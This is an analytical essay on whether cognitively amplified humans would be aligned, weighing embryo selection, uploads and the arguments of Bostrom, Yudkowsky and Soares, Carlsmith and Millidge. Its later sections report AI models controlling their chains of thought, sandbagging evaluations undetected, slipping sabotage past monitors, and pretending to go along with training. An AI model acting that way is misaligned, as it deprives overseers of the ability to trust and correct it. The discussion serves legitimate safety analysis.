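# Cognitively amplified humans as potentially unaligned superintelligences

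## What it means to amplify a human mind, and what "aligned" means for a person

Human intelligence amplification means any large increase in a person's ability to solve problems, whether the means are genes, drugs, brain implants or a software copy of the brain. For most of its history the idea belonged to medicine or to science fiction. It acquired a more pressing use when some researchers came to fear artificial superintelligence, a machine mind that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. If nobody knows how to make such a machine safe, they reason, it may be wiser to make people smarter first. That proposal raises a difficulty of its own. A person with abilities that nobody else can match could also do great harm, and the rest of humanity might be in no position to stop it. The difficulty concerns the person's own motives. (Someone who relies on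 a powerful AI system raises a further problem about the AI's goals, which is a different subject.)

### The routes, and where they stand

Embryo selection is the route closest to use. Couples who go through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and computes a polygenic score, a weighted sum of thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny statistical link to a trait. The parents then implant the embryo whose score they prefer, without any change to its DNA. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus among the companies that sell the service. It warns that the scores predict any one person's future poorly, partly because they also reflect social circumstances that run in the same families as the genes.

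In September 2026 Nucleus advertised a difference of 14 IQ points. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) points out that, in the company's own technical document, 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Few parents would otherwise have picked the lowest-scoring one, so the gain over an average embryo is a more realistic measure. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports from the same document that this gain is half the gap, about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

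A short calculation shows where these numbers come from and why they stay small. The expected gain from choosing the best embryo is roughly

gain = 15 × m × √(R² / 2)

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and R² is the share of the variation in intelligence that the score accounts for. The division by two is there because embryos of the same parents vary in their scores only half as much as unrelated people do. The term m is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the best of a batch and the batch's mean: 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. Nucleus puts R² at about 0.19. Ten embryos then yield 15 × 1.54 × 0.31, or about 7 points, as the company claims. Twenty embryos raise m only to 1.87 and the gain to between 8 and 9 points. A gain of 30 points from a single round of selection would take more than ten billion embryos.

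Better genetic scores would help, up to a limit. *Embryo selection*, an analysis based on genetic data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that common variants explain about a third of the variance in intelligence, which caps the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at 9 IQ points. The best score available then would have given about 3. A 2019 study in *Cell* also found a gain of about 3. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a more recent and sceptical analysis, simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of about 6 points for the best of ten. It also noted that when someone takes an IQ test twice within thirty days, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

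So the sceptics and the company disagree less about the average gain than about what a parent may conclude from it. The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can determine which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic screening is unproven and belongs only in supervised research. Its committee opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), excludes selection for nonmedical traits, including intelligence.

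Larger genetic gains would need techniques that no clinic offers. A radio report from WYSU (2026) describes what some futurists call the "Gattaca Stack", after the 1997 film: embryo screening combined with embryo editing, artificial wombs, and eggs and sperm grown in the laboratory. Laboratory-grown eggs and sperm matter most for the gains calculated above, because they would let a technician select an embryo, turn its cells into new eggs or sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and select again, accumulating several generations of gains before anyone is born. Editing would change the DNA directly, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants of tiny effect, so an editor would have to make a great many changes without mistakes. The first known births from edited embryos, which the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018, followed an attempt to alter a single gene to give resistance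 to HIV.

Estimates of how far off these techniques are remain guesswork. *HIA and X-risk part 2* is an essay about whether human intelligence amplification ("HIA") would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe from AI. In the discussion below it, one advocate guesses that spending between $200 million and $1 billion might make strong genetic amplification technically possible within five to ten years, after which the children would still have to grow up. Another participant's admittedly wild guess is about fifty years, because regulators would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before allowing a bolder attempt.

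The other routes are further from amplifying a human mind. Drugs such as modafinil and methylphenidate act on the brain's chemical signalling, and trials in healthy adults have found small improvements in attention and memory but no lasting rise in general ability. Brain implants would raise intelligence by connecting neurons to electronics. So far they have let some paralysed patients move a cursor or produce speech, which restores lost abilities but doesn't add any that healthy people lack. Emulation would mean scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run the result as a program, called an upload. Researchers have mapped the full wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, and even a complete wiring map would be far from enough to run a mind.

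No method available in late 2026 gives a large gain. Companies already sell one method, which by their own figures offers about a quarter of the smallest increase that advocates of amplification have in mind. Every claim about how people with greatly amplified minds would behave is therefore extrapolated from ordinary people, unusually able people or theory.

### Four levels of amplification

"Smarter humans" covers a very wide range, and it helps to fix four points on it.

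1. A gain of 30 to 50 IQ points. This is what the author of *HIA and X-risk part 2* means by strong amplification: "from average to genius or genius to world-class genius". Thirty points would carry an average person to about the 98th percentile, and fifty to a score that roughly one person in 2,300 reaches. Such people already exist, and they have colleagues and rivals who can follow what they do.
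2. Somewhat beyond the greatest scientists. Imagine a few people who would outdo Einstein or John von Neumann at the same sort of work. IQ is of little use as a measure here, because a score ranks a person against a population and at this height there is hardly anyone to rank against.
3. A mind copied or sped up in software. An upload need not be any cleverer than the person it came from. If it ran a thousand times faster, though, it would live through almost three years in a day, and ten thousand copies of it would amount to a large organisation with a single character.
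4. Full superintelligence. This is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters, and that began as a human one. Whether a biological brain could get there at all is doubtful; an upload, which engineers could go on modifying, might.

Much of the dispute over amplified people arises because writers have different levels of amplification in mind. Someone who observes that brilliant scientists have seldom tried to rule the world is using evidence about the lowest of the four levels, while someone who asks what a person would do once no army or court could resist them is thinking about the highest, so both can be right.

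Much then depends on how much amplification would be useful. One participant in the discussion of the essay suspects that an average gain of only 20 or 30 points might transform how humanity handles hard problems, because our species has only just become intelligent enough to develop technology. If so, most of the benefit might arrive well before anyone became too powerful to restrain. If making AI safe instead requires minds far beyond any that have lived, the useful level of amplification may also be the dangerous one. Smaller gains could also lead to larger ones, since people somewhat beyond the greatest scientists would be well placed to discover how to go further.

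### What "aligned" means for a person

The term "aligned" comes from AI research, where it roughly describes a system that pursues the goals its makers or humanity would want it to pursue. Applied to a person, it could mean several things, some of them plainly wrong. Obedience is a poor definition because being a good adult doesn't mean doing as instructed, and an obedient superintelligence would be only as safe as whoever it obeyed. Nor can it mean agreement with one's own values, since each half of a divided electorate would then have to call the other half unaligned.

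A more useful sense is weaker than either. An aligned person is disposed to act in ways the rest of humanity could accept, even when able to do otherwise. People can accept what they disagree with. They live under governments they voted against, and beside neighbours whose religion they think mistaken, without regarding them as a threat. An aligned person may also be vain, lazy or short-tempered, so long as he does not use an advantage over others to take from them what they would never agree to give up.

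The last clause is the hardest to meet. A treasurer who has never stolen under annual audit may be honest or merely careful, and his record is not enough to tell which, because the audit gives him a reason to behave either way. Alignment in this sense concerns what a person would do in a situation that, in most cases, has never arisen. That makes it hard to establish for anyone, and harder for someone whose situation would have no precedent.

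*HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that restricting amplification to good people would be largely infeasible and morally fraught, so a fair defence of amplification has to assume that it is open to everyone. The first users would also probably be unrepresentative. If society disapproves of the technology, those who use it anyway may tend to be reckless, overconfident or contemptuous of norms, and such parents might raise children with the same traits.

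### Why intelligence and goals are separate questions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, stated in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. On this account, intelligence is skill at finding means, which does not settle which ends to have. A sufficiently intelligent person would therefore not necessarily see what is right and do it.

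The thesis concerns possible minds in general, but an enhanced human would have a human brain and, in the genetic case, a human childhood. Intelligence and good character might go together in people even if logic doesn't require it, and whether they do is an empirical question. But because the two are logically separate, we can't assume that a method that raises intelligence will also improve character.

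Advocates of amplification draw the same line in their definitions. *HIA and X-risk part 2* defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems for which thinking is the bottleneck. This includes mathematics, engineering, charisma, good judgement, wisdom and empathy, but not kindness, agreeableness, emotional regulation or conscientiousness. Empathy presumably counts as skill at understanding others, which a con artist also needs. The author concedes that in practice intelligence will mean IQ, since traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase. Amplification will therefore probably not increase wisdom, even though the definition includes it.

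The essay illustrates the worry with a three-year-old who gains an adult's strength. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, not much would go wrong, but strength alone would lead to disaster. A person made more capable but no wiser might be in a similar position with dangerous technology. The analogy proves little by itself, because an enhanced adult would have as much self-control as anyone else, and the open question is whether that is enough. It does distinguish an enhanced human who means well but makes mistakes from one who makes few mistakes but doesn't mean well. Only the second case is a failure of alignment, though the two could be hard to tell apart from outside.

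### Why the question came up

The case for amplification rests on a particular view of AI. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes that everyone dies if anyone builds artificial general intelligence before the problem of aligning it is solved, that this problem is extremely difficult, that people will keep trying to build it regardless, and that it might come within ten years or not for many decades. To people who accept these assumptions, more human brainpower looks like one of the few things that could help, and the chance of a long wait makes it worth amplifying children who will not start work for twenty years or more. Those who expect AI sooner mostly think amplification will arrive too late to matter.

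Even an author sympathetic to cognitive amplification can list ways it might backfire. Clever people may prefer building AI to making it safe, since building it pays better and offers more tractable puzzles. Society also developed its methods of shaping and restraining its members by using them on ordinary people, and these methods may fail on someone far outside the usual range. Others would find it harder to understand what such a person was doing, notice their lies, punish their misconduct or pass on values to them in the first place.

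Critics argue that anyone who fears an unaligned machine should also fear an "unaligned" superintelligent human, perhaps more, because people have tribal loyalties, strong emotions and ingrained biases. Some would pair any gain in intelligence with a gain in compassion, which raises the question of who decides what counts as moral improvement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour amplification because, they argue, an enhanced human starts out with human motives, which nobody knows how to put into a machine. The AI researcher Beren Millidge replies that engineers can inspect and retrain an AI far more freely than they could a person, so an enhanced human would be harder to align. A third view is that all our evidence of human goodness comes from people whom others could check, so we can infer little from it about someone whom nobody can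 check.

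## The case that enhanced humans would be safe enough

Proponents of enhancing people hope to avoid having to design a good character for a superintelligence by starting with people who already have one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave this idea its standard form and called it augmentation. The book divides the ways of keeping a superintelligence from doing harm into limiting what it can do and shaping what it wants. Bostrom doubted that devices such as an automatic shutdown would restrain a mind much cleverer than the people who built them, so a great deal depends on what it wants.

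Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and raises its ability while taking care to preserve those motives. This avoids the work required by most other methods, which start with a machine that has no motives worth keeping. Its makers could write down rules or goals, though words like "harm" are hard to define. They could give it limited ambitions, such as answering questions and otherwise leaving the world alone, or a procedure for working out what people would want if they thought long and hard. Augmentation does not work for AI built from scratch, which has no acceptable motives to preserve, but it suits biological enhancement, brain implants and uploads. Bostrom remarked that it may become more appealing as we despair of the alternatives.

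Bostrom had reservations about augmentation. Human motivation is a messy and poorly understood product of evolution, and it might not survive a huge rise in ability. An imperfect upload could keep a person's intellect but lose part of the personality. Biological enhancement might also alter motives, though perhaps less. A project's sponsor would find it hard to get any guarantee about how the resulting mind would behave, whereas engineers might be able to prove things about a mathematically well-specified AI. That contrast is weaker now, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, and nobody can prove much about their goals. Augmentation therefore compares better with the AI systems that companies are building than with the kind Bostrom had in mind, although Millidge's point that engineers can at least inspect and retrain these systems still stands.

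Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a blog commentary on the book, adds that repeated enhancement might magnify whatever flaws a person began with, so enhancing a Florence Nightingale might be wonderful and enhancing a Hitler a nightmare. The commentary also imagines a benevolent person who becomes extremely intelligent and rational, concludes that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, and decides that humanity ought to end. The commentary treats this as corruption, but the person's motives need not be damaged. An intact wish to spare others suffering might lead a mind that reasons much further to a terrible conclusion.

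So safe augmentation requires more than Bostrom's summary suggests. The person's motives must be good to begin with, the enhancement must leave them intact, and motives that were harmless at ordinary ability must remain harmless once the person can think and do more.

### Researchers a step or two beyond Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares make these requirements easier to meet by asking for much less enhancement. They argue this in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think AI alignment has a solution but is going badly because researchers at today's level of intelligence can't tell a real solution from an attractive mistake. They compare these researchers to alchemists. Believing that alchemy can turn lead into gold ought to feel different from knowing how to do it with nuclear physics, yet people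 reliably fell for alchemy. Chemistry could recover from such errors because no alchemist's mistake could kill everyone.

Many AI researchers hope to have AI systems solve the alignment problem instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem the best humans can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposed solution was safe. They prefer enhanced humans because they think humans come "pre-aligned", in that the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else.

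The extra ability would mainly help researchers notice when they were wrong. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might learn to expect success only when they would in fact succeed. They would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident. The supplement cites Einstein as evidence that something like this can happen. He arrived at general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before anyone could observe its effect on satellite clocks. One such case shows that a mind can sometimes get a deep theory right with little feedback, but not that it can do so dependably, as the plan requires.

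The safety argument is that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as the rest of us. Yudkowsky and Soares see a vast difference in thought and motive between humans and AI, even AI trained to sound human, and they think modestly smarter humans would probably not differ from us in this way. The enhanced researchers also would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. They would need only enough ability to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, which on the four-level scale described earlier means going somewhat beyond the greatest scientists and stopping there.

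They do grant that a weak kind of human alignment problem would remain. Whenever some people act on behalf of others they have interests of their own, which economists call a principal-agent problem, and it matters far more when their job is to create a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to be tractable on three conditions:

- the people are visibly altruistic and charitable at the start;
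- their intelligence rises only slowly;
- they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives.

They add that it is "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. They claim only that this would be hard but less hopeless than controlling inscrutable machines. They also assume that governments have already stopped frontier AI development, since a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades to finish the work. They do not propose enhancement as a way to win a race against AI companies, and they are unsure that the biotechnology will work at all.

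Whether any institution could meet the last condition is a large question. The other two are easier to meet with some methods of enhancement than with others. A person needs a record to be visibly altruistic at the start, and an embryo selected or edited by its parents has none. Sponsors could wait until the enhanced children had grown up and recruit only the kind ones, but they would then be judging people cleverer than themselves. Going slowly is also easier with adults, who could take a small step, wait, and ask friends whether anything had changed. Genetic enhancement before birth can go slowly only across generations.

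The two conditions therefore favour methods that work on adults, and none of these yet gives a large gain. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page to the book, lists a 2023 analysis arguing that gene editing might significantly raise an adult's intelligence, but it lists far more material on altering embryos and reproductive cells. The page also argues that some very smart people are very altruistic, and that others have a chance of telling them from people who are "somewhat sociopathic". Few would deny the first claim. The second is modest for a plan of this size, because even good judges of character will sometimes be wrong, and an enhanced impostor would be better at deceiving them than an ordinary one.

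### How smarter people might lower the risk from AI

Enhanced people might also make the world safer without solving AI alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, collects the reasons for thinking so in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). One is that Yudkowsky recommends amplification and Benson-Tilsen trusts his judgement on this subject, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

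Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument applies what philosophers call the reversal test, which exposes bias towards the status quo. If making humanity less intelligent would not lower the risk of extinction by AI, the present level of intelligence would have to be the best one for a higher level not to be safer. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so a higher level is probably safer. He says this is not really a proof, and its first premise can be disputed. Someone could answer that a less intelligent humanity would be safer from AI because it would not have invented any. The present level may also be the best one, because society has fitted its restraints to it.

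A more intelligent society would also have less reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task. The usual argument for AGI is that it would cure diseases and make everyone rich, but the risk would be harder to justify if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases. A richer society would have more to spend on monitoring AI developers and educating very gifted children. Benson-Tilsen suspects that bad experiences at school push some of these children towards AI research, though he calls this speculation and says it could describe 4% or 40% of researchers.

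He also argues that doing good takes more knowledge than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but useful surgery requires a great deal of knowledge. Similarly, he argues, an AI that causes havoc is much easier to make than one that benefits humanity. Destructive projects can also often go through many failed attempts, while an aligned superintelligence may have to work the first time. Constructive projects are short of ideas, so extra brainpower ought to help them more than destructive ones.

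The argument is plausible for destruction but much less so for takeover, which here means one person, small group or AI system gaining control of the world that others cannot reverse. A would-be ruler has to persuade allies, anticipate opponents and perhaps succeed at the first attempt, and intelligence helps with each of these. If the danger from an enhanced person is takeover, a greater supply of good ideas is therefore not especially reassuring.

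Benson-Tilsen even sees an advantage in AI companies having smarter leaders. Most of these leaders don't want everyone to die, and he thinks that a cleverer person would more readily see that what they are building could kill them too. He acknowledges that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes concrete, and knowledge can make it concrete. For example, people who understand how HIV spreads recoil from a needle that has just been in an infected person's arm, although the virus is invisible. Researchers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings against AGI as ignorance if they came from many obviously cleverer people. These arguments depend on the warnings being right, so they will not persuade anyone who thinks AGI can be safe.

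Only one of Benson-Tilsen's arguments deals directly with the conduct of enhanced people. In general, he says, a strong moral majority keeps a deviating minority in check. When few people have a powerful technology, that minority may capture it, or those who have it may begin to deviate. If nearly everyone can have it, the majority's power to check the minority grows too. He stresses that this benefit depends on wide access. In *part 2* he weighs the opposing reasons.

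This safety plan differs from the one in the online supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a carefully chosen team inside an institution, while Benson-Tilsen describes a whole population whose members hold one another in check. A society could try to have both by opening enhancement to everyone and then recruiting researchers from among the enhanced. But the first generation would be small, and until more people were enhanced, neither protection would be complete.

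### Human values by default

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "enhanced human labor" to mean human work of much higher quality than anyone can do now. The workers might be biologically enhanced, use external tools such as brain-computer interfaces, or be uploads. He singles out uploads because they would share AI's advantages of speed and easy copying. All three options are attractive because the workers' motives would be human by default.

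*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) compares ways of solving the alignment problem. Human researchers might manage it unaided. If not, they might first build AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and solve the rest with their help. Carlsmith prefers this second approach and thinks it has a real chance. He turns to enhanced human labour if neither approach can work. The AI systems would need at least some human-like values, which people do not yet know how to instil reliably. Enhanced humans might have these values without anyone having to learn how to instil them.

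Carlsmith supports "suitably ethical and cautious" work on enhancement. His main worry is time, because the world might have to hold back AI for longer than it is willing to if AI is advancing quickly. He also notes that anyone who thinks fast, plentiful AI researchers as good as the best humans would fail needs to explain why enhanced humans would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the problem requires people who are better at recognising their own errors, but nobody has tested this.

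The claim that enhanced humans have human values "by default" is also true partly by definition. Carlsmith counts an upload as enhanced human labour only if the copying process preserves the person's motives, and otherwise classifies it as an AI. That is a reasonable way to draw the line, but an engineer would still have to find out whether a new upload had kept those motives.

### Where the argument needs enhancement to be modest

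Some steps of this case hold at much higher levels of enhancement than others. The claim about shared emotions and brain architecture is fairly robust. It holds for someone with 30 extra IQ points and probably for someone slightly smarter than Einstein. It would also hold for an accurate upload, at least until someone began to modify the program.

The claim that others could understand the enhanced person fails sooner, and the plan itself gives reason to doubt it. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers because ordinary ones cannot tell a sound alignment proposal from an unsound one. So when the enhanced researchers announce a solution, the rest of humanity will be unable to check it. That inability is also one of Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for not trusting a solution from an AI, so the difference must be that people can trust the motives of the enhanced. The premise that humans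 come pre-aligned therefore matters most when nobody can audit the work. Rival teams of enhanced researchers could check each other, and following a proof is often easier than finding one. Both would help a good deal, provided the teams did not share an interest in misleading everyone else.

Limiting someone's ability also does not limit their power. People who know how to align a superintelligence may be able to choose whom it is aligned with. A researcher only slightly cleverer than von Neumann who controlled an obedient superintelligence could do much of what a full human-derived superintelligence could do. The supplement addresses the fear that enhanced people would lose their minds as they grew. It is less helpful against the fear that they would keep ordinary human minds and ambitions but have no equals. The three conditions, and above all the institution, are needed mainly for this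 second case.

Carlsmith makes the general version of this point in a footnote to his proposal. He suspects people feel safe among other humans largely because society limits what any one person can do, and he knows of no historical pattern of people refusing to take over when they had a good chance of succeeding. He writes that if enhanced people had the same opportunities for takeover that make advanced AI frightening, we should not assume they would be safe. He adds that humans are not especially "corrigible", meaning willing to let others shut them down or modify them.

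It is also unclear where enhancement would stop. The plan assumes that people a step or two beyond Einstein could solve the problem, but there is no evidence that this much enhancement would be enough. If the first enhanced researchers reported that the problem was still too hard, the argument for enhancing them would seem to justify going further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's January 2024 strategy statement, which Carlsmith quotes, gave uploading as its example of the enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares favoured. Enhancing an upload slowly would leave most of its advantages unused.

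### What remains at the higher levels

Some critics think a pure gain in speed would be relatively harmless. In the discussion of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a commenter argues that preserving someone's preferences while raising their intelligence is as unsolved for humans as for AI, unless the only improvement is faster processing. In *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, another reader points out that brain injuries can change character dramatically. He would rather start with an engineered AI that had passed years of tests than with an upload of a decent person. Such injuries show that character depends on physical details that nobody yet knows how to protect, though the comparison is imperfect because injury destroys tissue and enhancement would aim to add capacity.

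*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* extends the optimistic case to superintelligence, imagining people whose brains work together with a digital system through an implant. It mainly argues that people can observe their own thoughts and feelings, while AI companies see little of what goes on inside their models. A person who became more intelligent and more introspective at the same time could notice a value starting to shift and correct it. Many of the ways such a mind might go wrong would also be self-limiting. The essay describes a patient who found that an electrode in her brain gave her erotic pleasure, and who pressed the button until she neglected everything else. Someone in that state would be too impaired to seize power. Changes that leave ability intact, such as a gradual loss of sympathy for outsiders, are more dangerous.

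The essay therefore proposes selecting people with long careers of helping others, good reports from close friends and measurable signs of empathy, and enhancing them in groups so that no one becomes superintelligent alone. Its author admits to having no tool for changes that are hard to predict, and no design for an implant that would raise intelligence while preserving introspection. The argument also assumes that the person would want to correct the shift, but someone whose sympathies had narrowed might see the change clearly and regard it as growing up.

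A commenter on the essay thinks kindness is the wrong trait to select for. In a much more powerful mind, general kindness could become a desire to maximize happiness, and existing people might not be the most efficient way to produce it. He would instead look for people who have kept promises that required sacrifice, without expecting a reward, and ask them to commit to the humans already alive. The author replies that killing people to make room for others would not be kind.

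The commenter proposes a more specific trait than "good motives", and sponsors could look for it in a person's past. But every promise in that past was between rough equals. At the highest level of enhancement, the person would still have to keep faith with people who could no longer be colleagues, critics or rivals and could offer nothing in return.

At that level, the remaining argument for optimism is that a human-derived superintelligence would begin with some understanding of why people matter to each other, which its makers would not have had to invent. Someone who expects AI built from scratch to kill everyone can reasonably call this safe enough, even if the enhanced person has a serious chance of becoming a tyrant. Someone who thinks engineers will probably learn to align AI has much less reason to accept that risk.

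## The case that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI

In a November 2025 essay, Millidge argued that making people vastly more intelligent would raise the same alignment problem as AI, with fewer ways to solve it, because engineers can inspect, correct and copy an AI in ways that are impossible with a person. Arguments for enhancement assume the reverse, that a person is easier to trust than a machine.

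### Ten million enhanced people a year

In the scenario Millidge calls the biosingularity, technicians use the whole "Gattaca Stack", from laboratory-grown eggs to artificial wombs, and start with millions or even billions of embryos. He thinks average IQs might eventually reach 300 or more, but warns that this assumes the effects of genetic variants add up, which may stop being true as selection grows more extreme.

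His cost estimate is very rough. IVF with a surrogate mother costs about $100,000 today. At that price, $1 trillion, the scale of spending on AI data centres, would pay for ten million enhanced people a year, about as many babies as are born in China. The true cost might be higher because of the extra sequencing and selection, or lower because of automation. Enhanced people would then earn enough to pay for more like themselves, so their numbers would grow exponentially.

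Millidge concludes that the biosingularity is at least 40 to 50 years away. He allows 15 to 30 years for the technology to be ready on this scale, at least 20 more for the children to grow up, and some years after that before they solve anything difficult. The advocate who guessed five to ten years was estimating when a well-funded effort could do it at all, which is much easier than doing it on this scale.

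Most advocates also want less than an IQ of 300, which is more than thirteen standard deviations above the mean. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of seven standard deviations, an IQ of about 205, which roughly one person in a trillion would reach by chance, and describes going further as an unnecessary risk. Part of Millidge's argument therefore addresses a plan few people defend. But he points out that millions of people as clever as the cleverest who ever lived would change the economy almost as much as AI might. That would be enough for his main worry, which is that everyone else would come to depend on the decisions of a group they could not replace. If that group did not care about their welfare, ordinary people might slowly lose control of their future or even die out.

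### Motives that nobody has to guess at

AI researchers worry that a future system might want power, hide it, and behave well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Millidge argues that people are already known to behave this way. Evolution gave us desires for survival, power, pleasure and status that often conflict with the common good. Clever people without a conscience deceive others and plan coups, and so do ordinary people in some circumstances. People also know how to "play the training game", giving their teachers or assessors what they want to see for as long as the assessment lasts. Millidge adds that wealth and power tend to make people worse over time.

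All of this is true, but it is only part of what we know about people. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a direct reply to Millidge, adds that most people think it very bad to kill or steal, and would not kill anyone in normal circumstances. It also suggests that a few people may care about humanity so deeply that they would stay kind to everyone alive even after an enormous gain in ability. We know both people's selfish drives and the restraints on them, whereas nobody has comparable experience of the motives of advanced AI. The reply is weakest where it relies on "normal circumstances", since an enhanced person's circumstances might not be normal.

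Selfish drives alone don't make someone unaligned in the sense used here, so much depends on whether anyone could find and correct a dangerous motive in an enhanced person. Millidge compares people with AI in six respects and thinks AI has the advantage in all of them.

### Knowing how the mind was made

Millidge argues that by the time engineers build an AI as capable as a person, they will know the data it learned from, what its training rewarded, and the procedure that turned these into behaviour. Nobody has a comparable account of the brain. Someone who controls only a child's genome would also need to know in fine detail how genetic differences shape personality, which he considers at least as hard as predicting what an AI will learn from its training.

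Experiments are also harder with humans. Engineers can train many AI systems and vary the training each time, while geneticists mostly have to look for correlations among existing people, because the alternative is to create babies as test subjects and wait twenty years for the result. The correlations become unreliable at the far end of the range, where they matter most for Millidge's scenario, because there are hardly any people there to study. A commenter on the reply, who is on the other side of the argument, adds that if many people in a genetic study cheated on their tests, selecting embryos by the resulting score might also favour a tendency to cheat.

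Supporters of enhancement answer that they don't need this knowledge. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* relies on the brain architecture and emotions that enhanced people would share with the rest of us. The reply to Millidge makes the argument explicit. If a mind's values vary fairly smoothly with how the mind is built, and people who grow up in present societies have pretty good values, then somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies should too. Parents have never understood the brain, yet most raise decent children. Voters and politicians would also have better first guesses about millions of Einsteins than about millions of AI systems.

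It is unclear how large a change "somewhat" covers. The reply's author notes that brains are hard to enlarge and that the present gene pool contains a limited number of variants that raise intelligence, so for a long time an enhanced person would be an unusual combination of ordinary parts. That is reassuring at 30 extra IQ points but much less so at an IQ of 300, because many small changes can add up to a large one. But Millidge says we could predict as little about people at that level as we can about the effects of the next large increase in an AI's computing power. If so, the uncertainty at very high IQs gives him no reason to prefer AI. Today's AI developers know exactly how their systems were trained but still don't know what goals those systems have.

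### Reading thoughts

Many AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and overseers can read this "chain of thought". Millidge expects oversight to remain possible even if AI systems switch to "neuralese", reasoning in strings of numbers inside the network. Researchers can train a simple detector to find a particular idea in the numbers, or feed them to a copy of the model and ask it to explain them. He thinks the numbers can't be too obscure, because the model itself has to use them at the next step. Overseers can also inspect the model this way without disturbing or alerting it. Brain scanners, by contrast, have recovered some words and images from people's thoughts but nothing that would expose a plot, and people know when they are being scanned.

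Of the six comparisons, this one has held up worst. In July 2025, before Millidge wrote, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the opportunity to read models' reasoning might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which would make it hard for them to hide anything there. But in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors.

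OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded in November that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. Models get better at reasoning without writing anything down, and some training methods give them more control over what they do write. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

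Astra also does part of its reasoning by passing information repeatedly through the same network layers without producing text. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that outside experts mainly feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of the design to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the design.

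These findings don't make AI as opaque as a person. Astra's evasions came largely from tests in which people had told it to evade, and OpenAI found that it broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. One expert whom Kahn quotes says written reasoning was also among the few things that let investigators reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. But AI's advantage is smaller than it was in 2025 and seems to be shrinking as models become more capable. Millidge's fallback, decoding the numbers inside the network, is less certain than he suggests, because a network may be able to use those numbers even if people can't interpret them.

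People can also judge each other to some extent without reading thoughts, by noticing inconsistencies, asking mutual friends, and remembering who kept a promise. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that these methods may fail on someone much cleverer than the people using them.

### Controlling what the mind learns

Developers have only loose control over the first stage of an AI's training because it uses so much text. In later stages, they write much of the material themselves and build simulated settings for the AI to practise in, and Millidge expects these stages to matter more and more. People could also keep an AI in a simulation for as long as they need to test it. A child, by contrast, lives in the real world, finds its own books and friends, and draws its own conclusions from what adults say. Most people can remember an authority whose message was so obviously propaganda that they believed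 the opposite.

Millidge argues that an AI that learns by imitating text can't pretend to go along with its training. He admits that an AI that learns by trial and reward might, and that this worries researchers a good deal. His admission weakens the contrast with humans, because much of an AI's later training works by trial and reward. Developers therefore gain control over what the AI sees at the same stage that they start using a method that may teach it to pretend.

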